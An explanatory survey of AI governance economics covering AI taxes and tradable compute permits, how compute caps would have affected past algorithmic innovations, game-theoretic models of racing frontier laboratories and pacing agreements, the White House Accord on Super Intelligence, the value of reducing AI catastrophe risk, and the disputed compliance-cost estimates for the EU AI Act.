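In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Faivre and Cen separate three purposes of an AI tax: correcting harmful activity, redistributing gains and losses, and paying for regulators. Recent proposals pursue different purposes, and few aim to prevent catastrophes.

| Proposal | What it taxes or limits | Main aim | Effect on training a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
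| Electricity tax on data centres | Electricity | Protect residents and the environment | Makes it slightly more expensive |
| Permits for inference | Power used to run finished models | Energy efficiency and access for small firms | None |
| Token tax | Sales of AI output to final users | Revenue | None |
| FLOP tax | Computation | Revenue | Makes it more expensive if the tax covers training |
| Permits for compute and robots | New computing capacity and robots | Delay superintelligence and share income | Limits the capacity available |

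Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen note that the effects of an energy tax depend on what is taxed. A tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Utilities build for the demand they expect, so households may end up paying for capacity that data centres do not use. Ohio addressed this without a tax by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years.

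Energy taxes are a weak tool for safety because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in the preprint *AI Cap-and-Trade* that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries. A tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which other researchers have proposed, would cost the company about $16m a year on that electricity.

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits instead, for inference only. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would harm research. Companies would receive free allowances of electrical power to spend on computation, and efficient ones could sell what they did not need. In their model, a company that does x units of computation has a loss of x^(−k) from its system's errors and pays a per unit. If it can sell unused permits at price b, it chooses

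x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company does 10 units of computation without a permit system and about 7.1 if permits sell for 0.01 each. The permit price works like a tax, even when the company gets its permits free, because it could sell any permit it doesn't use. The number of free permits therefore affects its profit but not how much computation it does.

This proof assumes that each company's allowance is fixed, but under the proposal it grows with the company's computation. The allowance equals the number of operations the company performs, times a benchmark for power per operation, times an adjustment factor. A company that just meets the benchmark could double its computation and receive double the allowances, perhaps after a delay. The scheme would reward using less power per operation, as Bornstein and Bedi want, but it would not fix the total number of allowances.

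A token tax is meant to raise revenue. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. In the conference paper *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) worry that AI will replace workers whose wages governments now tax. They propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale that final users would pay, but not businesses that buy AI to produce other goods or services.

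Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on FLOP because computation is an unstable measure of economic value. If a developer halves the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, the FLOP tax halves too, although the text still replaces the same amount of work. This is a good argument if the aim is revenue, but a FLOP tax is better for saving energy because it rewards the developer for the improvement. The token tax would also be less stable than they suggest, because they define it as a percentage of the price, so it would fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

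Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) disagree with them about the long run. Their September survey, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, judges each policy by how much it would reduce inequality. They expect that once AI can do every essential job, AI software will be abundant, and scarce chips and robots will earn most of the income. A token tax would then raise little, while a tax on compute, paid out equally to everyone, would keep working. Irwin and colleagues limit their case to an earlier period, when labour's share of income is falling but people are still the main consumers, so the disagreement is mostly about which period a government should plan for.

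The proposal closest to a safety cap is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries cap their production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits to companies, and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a capital tax combined with a basic income, but think permits are harder to evade because companies must buy them before building anything.

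The cap would allow fourfold growth each year, about as fast as the compute behind leading models already grows, so it would bind mainly if AI made chip and robot production grow much faster than it does now. In the scenario, the US limit in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. The LessWrong post *plan a by ai 2040* argues that the price would probably be higher under the scenario's assumptions, that the robot cap would slow economic growth significantly, and that it would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

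### What past research would have fitted under a cap

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on compute just as they weaken a fixed threshold. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. But researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress.

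Barnett tested this idea in the workshop paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the computation in the experiments that each original paper reported and recorded the hardware where he could. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations used almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run.

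The next table counts how many of Barnett's 36 innovations would have fitted under different caps.

| Cap on total FLOP | Innovations below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 |
| 10²² | 24 |
| 10²³ | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 |

Even a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, would have allowed half of the innovations. Barnett finds about the same result for a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and for a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the innovations were equally valuable, which he does not claim, required compute would still fall about 1.7-fold a year without half of them.

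A cap would probably matter more for recent research than the average suggests. All eight of the 2024 innovations on the list used more than 10²¹ FLOP. Barnett considers a rule that gives each researcher or developer 10²¹ FLOP a month. Under that rule, one of DeepSeek's 2024 innovations, which used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, would have taken 13 years. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount they used rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap at that level might slow progress by then. But it would forbid training runs a tenth the size of those that trigger the EU's duties.

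These figures could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones earlier. The list also excludes secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and improvements made after pre-training, which have become more important.

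Scarce compute also changes what researchers look for. Bornstein and Bedi think US limits on chip exports encouraged Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. They want mild pressure of this kind because efficient AI uses less energy. But if a government caps compute to prevent dangerous capabilities, more efficient methods would weaken the cap.

### Evasion and moving abroad

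Suppose developers in the tax example can move their computing abroad for an extra $25m per unit. This is less than the $40m tax, so they move everything and use 55 or 95 units in total, depending on demand. The government collects nothing. If the harm is local, such as higher electricity bills near data centres, moving removes it from the country. If the harm is global, as with a catastrophe, developers use 15 units more than they should and have also paid to move. The highest tax that keeps computing in the country is just under $25m, and it still allows 95 units when demand is high.

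A national cap of 60 units fails in a different way. When demand is low, the last unit under the cap is worth only $20m to developers, so none of them move abroad. When demand is high, which is when the government most needs the cap, they run another 35 units abroad and the total passes the 70 units that trigger the catastrophe.

A tax that covers only some developers could still affect safety if those developers stay. In Jensen and colleagues' model with two identical developers, a small tax on one changes the risk in the same direction as a tax on both, and by about half as much. A government whose developers have a foreign rival would still need to know whether θ is above α/β.

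Bornstein and Bedi would give companies free allowances partly to stop them from relocating, as several carbon markets do. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer is, so companies could not avoid the tax by moving their servers. Tax revenue from computing equipment is more exposed to relocation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates this with a calibration in which a country's share of servers determines how much income from the equipment it can tax at source, while profits from owning the AI model can be shifted between countries wherever the servers are.

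A company could avoid a tax on token sales by running an openly available model on its own machines, and a provider could report fewer tokens than it billed for. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts from outside, charge a standard amount when that fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. They acknowledge that the first two methods do not work yet, so a tax today would need the most intrusive one. Large countries could also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries act together to resist such pressure.

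Limits on specialised AI chips would push evaders towards ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even a government trying this would need to use 5% to 10% of the world's computers, which it could not do secretly. That protection would weaken if economic growth greatly increased the supply of consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to roughly double, the AI Futures Project's plan would require permits for consumer chips, a redesign to prevent their use in AI training, or both.

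## Speed limits for competing laboratories

The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend applies to a single laboratory. Competing laboratories have an extra reason to hurry, because one that slows down may lose the market to a rival that does not. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of rival companies soon supported him, while critics warned that government limits could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

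Gan's (2026) preprint, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three laboratories that race with three bound by a single limit on research. In the model, the racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. Gan calibrated the model, choosing its numbers to match stated targets instead of estimating them from data.

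### How compute turns into capability

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Each laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. A laboratory's total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever it does. If x is the share that goes to capability research, capability grows each month by

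φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(F) measures how productive research is with help from a model of capability F, and Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed.

A laboratory that halves its research share x from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months to get from F = 0 to F = 1, compared with 18 at full speed. The total research required is the same at any pace. Because compute quadruples in a year, its square root doubles, so the research accumulated by month T is proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). At T = 18, the bracket equals 1.83. Halving x divides √x by 1.41, so the bracket has to be 1.41 times larger, or 2.59. Then 2^(T/12) is 3.59, and T is 22.1.

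Cutting research in half therefore delays arrival by only about four months, partly because of the square root and partly because the slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. A long delay needs a drastic cut, such as Gan's common rule, which leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research. The same formula then puts arrival at 69 months. By then each laboratory has about 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so 0.06% of it is more than the entire original stock. This result depends on the strong assumption that chip supplies keep doubling every six months for almost six years.

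### How delay changes the danger

The hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the hazard from using a model of capability F, which accumulates over time. The term k(F) × speed is the hazard from training a stronger model, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. If 5% of compute goes to safety research, a year of work cuts the hazard of every later model to 36% of what it would have been. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

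Delay keeps the world exposed to each model for longer, but each model arrives when more is known about making it safe. With a takeoff of 69 months instead of 18, the final model arrives after 51 more months of safety research, which makes it about 80 times less dangerous. In Gan's calibration, this reduction in danger far outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only add months of danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule.

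### Why each laboratory goes faster than all three would choose

Each laboratory in the model tries to maximise the value of its own business at the end of the takeoff. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three businesses. If none occurs, one laboratory wins a prize representing commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

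For a laboratory choosing alone, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% from having the money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning. Delaying alone removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three laboratories. It therefore waits another month only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least 0.0825, three times 0.0275. Under a common rule, the three arrive together, so waiting doesn't change anyone's odds, and they keep delaying until another month would lower H by only 0.0025.

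Two forces separate these numbers. One is the contest for the prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: a laboratory that slows down also protects its rivals, and ignores that benefit. The table shows what happens when Gan removes either or both. (The 37 months comes from the formula above.)

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
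|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the danger to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize, so speed does not help | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

How much of the excess risk the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 points of that reduction, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its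 speed adds, which triples the effect of any private reason to hurry.

A policy that addressed only one of these forces could therefore reduce the risk considerably. If a regulator charged each laboratory in advance for the danger it imposed on the others, the model implies a risk of 33%, even though the race for the prize would continue. Publication could in theory remove both forces. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all of them equally. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

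The racing share and the risk also depend on the number of laboratories. With two instead of three, the share falls to 11% and the risk to 53%. With four or five, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk to 81%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in their working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in the model split scarce resources between speed and safety, and dividing the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. A possible explanation is that a firm that drops out still suffers the disaster a rival causes. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the environments they study, as do limits on resources, commitment devices,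 and cautious public entry into the race. In Gan's experiment, by contrast, a new laboratory brings its own compute, so a merger also removes chips from the race.

### What the numbers rest on

The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026. The post gives these figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It is also the source of the three companies and of a guess that outside risk assessors with the power to enforce limits could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan uses that guess to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. The large benefit of waiting therefore depends on a guess about a different policy.

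Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, then calculated how strongly the market must reward a head start to make that worthwhile. The 91% therefore depends partly on this assumption. If the prize is a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, and the reward for a head start stays the same, the share of compute put into capability research falls to 8% and the risk falls to 49%.

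For a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no reward for a head start makes 50% the equilibrium share. A short takeoff spreads the same 75% risk over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and finishing quickly avoids more risk. At full speed, another month of delay lowers H by about 0.082 in an 18-month takeoff but by only 0.046 in a nine-month one. If Gan keeps the reward for a head start from the 18-month case, the laboratories in a nine-month takeoff race at 95% and the risk is 77%, so the general conclusion still holds.

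The assumed level of danger matters more. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if second, and 44% on average. The fit fails again when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a figure of 5% to 10%, though the model's figure should be somewhat higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. Scaling Gan's results down to a 5% risk suggests that the best common rule would leave about a quarter of compute for capability research. As in the case worked out above, the takeoff would last about 22 months, and the risk would fall to about 4%. Someone who accepts the model but not the 75% risk could reasonably conclude that a speed limit is hardly worth the trouble.

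Finally, the common rule maximises the three laboratories' combined profits, much as a cartel would, rather than social welfare. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting years for better AI, which would favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour going slower.

### One laboratory's restraint and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three. If one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each could improve its odds of winning by breaking it.

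On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reprints much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including whether they hack other systems
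- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

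Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its research share and does not change the rewards for speed. Audits could still make development safer. If they pushed every laboratory to put 25% of its compute into safety, the laboratories in the model would race harder, moving all the remaining 75% into capability research, but the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would fall to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the laboratories sped up in response.

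The claim about speed is closer to an assumption than a finding. Each laboratory in the model picks one research share for the whole takeoff, and its safety effort is fixed, so nothing an auditor discovers can lead it to stop a training run. Real auditors might find problems that take months to fix, and under the accord the board committee should make sure they are fixed. Customers might also prefer audited models, which would weaken the reward for arriving first. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the monitoring works. Only a narrower conclusion follows, which is that nothing in the accord's text limits speed and turning its four layers into law would not change that.

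An agreement to limit speed could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on research and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### When laboratories can respond to each other

The laboratories in Gan's model never change their speed, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 preprint, two firms can change their speeds at any time within a range from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

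A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both advance exactly at the speed of safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. With a constant disaster hazard λ above the threshold and a discount rate r, racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each firm and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Both firms do better by pacing when

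λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms could. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by only 5% a year, so both prefer pacing if the annual hazard of racing is above 5%.

Each firm might still be tempted to edge ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses, which limits the value of a lead. They find that only racing survives when the hazard is low, and only pacing survives when it is high. In between, both strategies are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. A public agreement might matter in that middle range even without penalties, if it changed those expectations. This is the main reason to doubt Gan's claim that a voluntary pledge on speed would always fail.

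Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep a new model secret until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. External evaluators could help if rivals learned the results, but the accord doesn't require firms to publish them.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents did, which fits the racing follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the game was short, and the analysis that found these patterns was exploratory and not preregistered. The risk of an unsafe choice also fell only on the player who made it, so the experiment cannot show whether people hold back to protect a rival.

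### What laboratories do with the extra time

Under Gan's common rule, a 12-month delay still leaves a 47% risk, because each laboratory keeps only 5% of its compute in safety research. A companion preprint, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), changes the 5% assumption and reaches a very different result. It examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline under which no capability arrives more than 12 months late.

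Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The deadline allows 30 months. The two promises therefore cannot both be kept if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

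Gan favours putting all compute into safety first and then repeating the full-speed development path. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original path with 12.5% of it instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. At the lowest productivity for which both promises can be kept under this plan, the catastrophe risk is 8%. Customers lose all the AI services they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. Within one family of models, a delay of about a year can leave a risk of either 47% or 8%, depending on how laboratories use the delay.

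The delay can also be zero. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that diverts extra compute from customers to safety and uses it early, without changing capability research. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A rule on compute shares fixes the arrival dates and lets the risk vary with that productivity, while a risk ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. The choice between them resembles the choice between a tax and a cap when costs are uncertain.

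The AI Futures Project proposes four tools, which range from simple to demanding:

1. A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research.
3. A rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
4. A limit on each company's risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

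Minimum shares come closest to Gan's common rule. They would leave 5% for capability research, which by the earlier formula makes the takeoff last about 33 months. A company could cheat by labelling capability work as safety work, so the proposal would require it to publish the results of its safety work and most of the code. A company that cheated would then pay for research its competitors could use.

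The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit if regulators can run it well. Fixed shares mostly slow the early part of the takeoff, when delay is least useful, whereas a risk limit slows companies most near the end. But assessors would have to estimate an unprecedented risk, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute share that applies equally to all companies.

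### A rival abroad

The 12-month deadline represents a foreign competitor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that competitor directly. The follower starts six months behind the leading country and gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader stopped, this spread would slow as the gap closed, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

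In this model, some domestic speed limits raise global risk. A monthly risk ceiling and a rule against using recent models for research both lower the risk from the leader's own laboratories. But they slow development near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The late slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants is therefore a disadvantage if a foreign rival keeps racing.

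Two countries can avoid this by pausing together, if each can detect a secret advance in time to respond. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause, so the follower needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier and gains more by cheating. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter cheating. Once the response time drops below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

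| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

The pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario lasts five years, longer than any of these. Gan assumed how much the two countries value winning and avoiding catastrophe, so the number of months is only illustrative. The mechanism is more robust, because a limit on capability that leaves chip production alone gives cheaters access to more chips each year. The *AI 2040* scenario does cap chip production, which should slow that growth. A long pause can last only if verification becomes cheaper or faster, and even then mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

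### How much risk faster growth could justify

None of these race models addresses whether the benefits of advanced AI could be worth the danger. The economist Charles Jones takes up that question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which, in Gan's summary, examines when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. The answer depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer when they are already well off.

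Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10m, which implies a willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a person with 40 years left who consumes $50,000 a year, each year of life is then worth about five years' consumption. The table gives the highest risk of death such a person should accept if AI would either kill everyone or permanently raise consumption. These cut-offs are an illustration and do not come from Jones.

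| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 12% | 32% | Close to 100% |
| Half the last | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| A quarter of the last | 7% | 9% | 9% |

Gan's racing risk of 75% is far above almost every cut-off. Even in the top row, consumption would have to rise more than three-million-fold to justify it. The 47% risk under a common rule with a 12-month limit is also too high unless growth is enormous. The 6% risk under the full common rule is below the cut-off in every case, so under these assumptions people would prefer a slow takeoff to none.

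The same numbers give a rough estimate of the pace the public would choose. In the top row, with a tenfold rise, a year of life is worth 7.3 units after AI arrives and 5 before, so a person loses about 0.19 units by waiting another month. Someone who would live for 34 years after arrival has about 250 units at stake, and gains from another month's delay if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone with ten years left would require a cut of about 0.26 points. Under their common rule, the laboratories stop waiting when another month would cut the risk by about 0.25 points. Under these assumptions, older people would want roughly the pace that the laboratories would agree on, while younger people would want to go more slowly. The calculation ignores future generations. It also ignores the chance that AI would lengthen lives, which would raise the acceptable risk.

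Jones's 2025 working paper estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk. The $100,000 a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if that spending eliminated the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

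## What governments estimated their AI rules would cost

Before passing a safety law, a government usually estimates what firms will have to spend to comply, which is narrower than Jones's estimate of what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. The European Commission did this for the AI Act in 2021 and for a proposed directive on AI liability in 2022, and California has done it for its privacy rules. The AI Act estimates cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that assesses students, but not the duties that depend on training compute.

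### Systems, hours and wages

Governments usually estimate the cost of an AI rule by multiplying the number of systems it covers by the hours of work each one needs and by an hourly wage. Suppose firms run 20,000 AI systems, and a rule for high-risk systems requires 400 hours of work on each at €60 an hour, or €24,000 per system. If 5% of the systems are high-risk, the rule covers 1,000 of them and costs €24m. If 15% are, it costs €72m. Officials can check the hours by asking firms that do similar work, but the high-risk share depends on a legal definition that lawmakers may still be negotiating.

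The Dutch government developed this approach, called the Standard Cost Model, to measure the burden of paperwork, and almost all EU member states later adopted it. The German version adds tables of standard times, in minutes, for activities such as filling in a form or holding a meeting.

### The cost study behind the AI Act

The European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the cost of the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used the German tables. Their unit is €170,000 of AI spending, roughly the price of one customised system. A €340,000 system counts as two units, so estimated compliance costs rise in proportion to the price. The table shows their annual estimate for one unit, with hours rounded.

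| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | €0 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | €0 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

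The total is about 17% of the unit's price. Most of it comes from extra staff (€12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time post) and security testing (another €5,000). The estimate values other working hours at €32 each, the EU average wage for the information and communication industry. Most of the experts at a workshop said this was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total to about 24% of the price if the other items stayed the same.

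Renda and colleagues then scaled up the cost for one unit to the whole EU. They took a low and a high forecast of global AI spending and assumed that the EU's share was 22%, which put EU spending in 2025 at €31.7bn or €66.3bn. That is about 186,000 or 390,000 units. If every unit had to comply, the cost in 2025 would be €5.5bn or €11.4bn.

Two adjustments reduce these figures. The first counts only the 10% of AI systems assumed to be high-risk. The second excludes work that firms would do without the law, since most developers already test whether their systems are accurate. Renda and colleagues assumed that this second adjustment could cut costs by at most half. They applied the full reduction to the IT industry and smaller reductions to other sectors, according to how intensively those sectors use data. They also assumed that the other sectors would largely catch up by 2025, which raised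 the average reduction from 9% to 36%.

With both adjustments, the cost in 2025 is between €347m and €726m. If the other sectors had not caught up, the upper figure would be about €1bn.

Certification costs extra because an outside body has to check that a system meets the requirements. Renda and colleagues put this at €16,800 to €23,000 per unit, and including it doubles their upper cost estimate for 2025 to about €1.5bn. Some of the inputs come from products that have little to do with AI; the figure of 150 hours for paperwork, for example, is how long it takes to document a laptop.

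The certification estimate also assumes that an outside body examines every high-risk product individually. Experts on medical devices told the researchers that certification bodies rarely, if ever, examine software this way. Exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, and the bodies fear legal consequences if they miss a defect. They usually assess the firm's quality management system instead, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting products.

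### Why one estimate was thirteen times another

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) used the same study to reach a far larger figure, a cost to the European economy of more than €30bn by 2025. The Center is a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. Newspapers repeated its figure. The study's researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They thought the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by the high forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

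The yearly tables in the original study support this explanation. The next table adds them up for the same five years under different assumptions.

| Systems that must comply | Work firms do anyway | Market forecast | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Not deducted | High | €31.3bn |
| All | Deducted | High | €24.2bn |
| 10% | Deducted | High | €2.4bn |
| 10% | Deducted | Low | €1.0bn |

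The share of systems that must comply changes the total by a factor of ten, the market forecast by a factor of 2.3, and the deduction by a factor of 1.3. CEPS says the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. With that range, the €2.4bn would become €1.2bn to €3.6bn.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, also said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk." The Center had counted whole sectors, including education, finance and health, which together make up about 35% of the economy. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular applications within a sector. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every program a school uses.

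CEPS is right to reject the €30bn figure, because the Act's main requirements never applied to all AI. Applying even the Center's 35% would have reduced it to about €11bn if AI spending were spread across sectors like the rest of the economy. But the 10% is an assumption too. Renda and colleagues say the true share is unknown, and that businesses will change what they build in response to the law. For example, developers could redesign high-risk systems to fall outside the definition, much as model developers could stay below a compute threshold.

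Neither forecast came true, because the high-risk rules had still not taken effect when the EU postponed them in July 2026.

### What a small firm would pay

The second dispute was about the cost to a single firm. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that required a quality management system. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false. CEPS pointed out that its study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up such a system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. It thought the Center had probably added €330,000 and €71,400 together.

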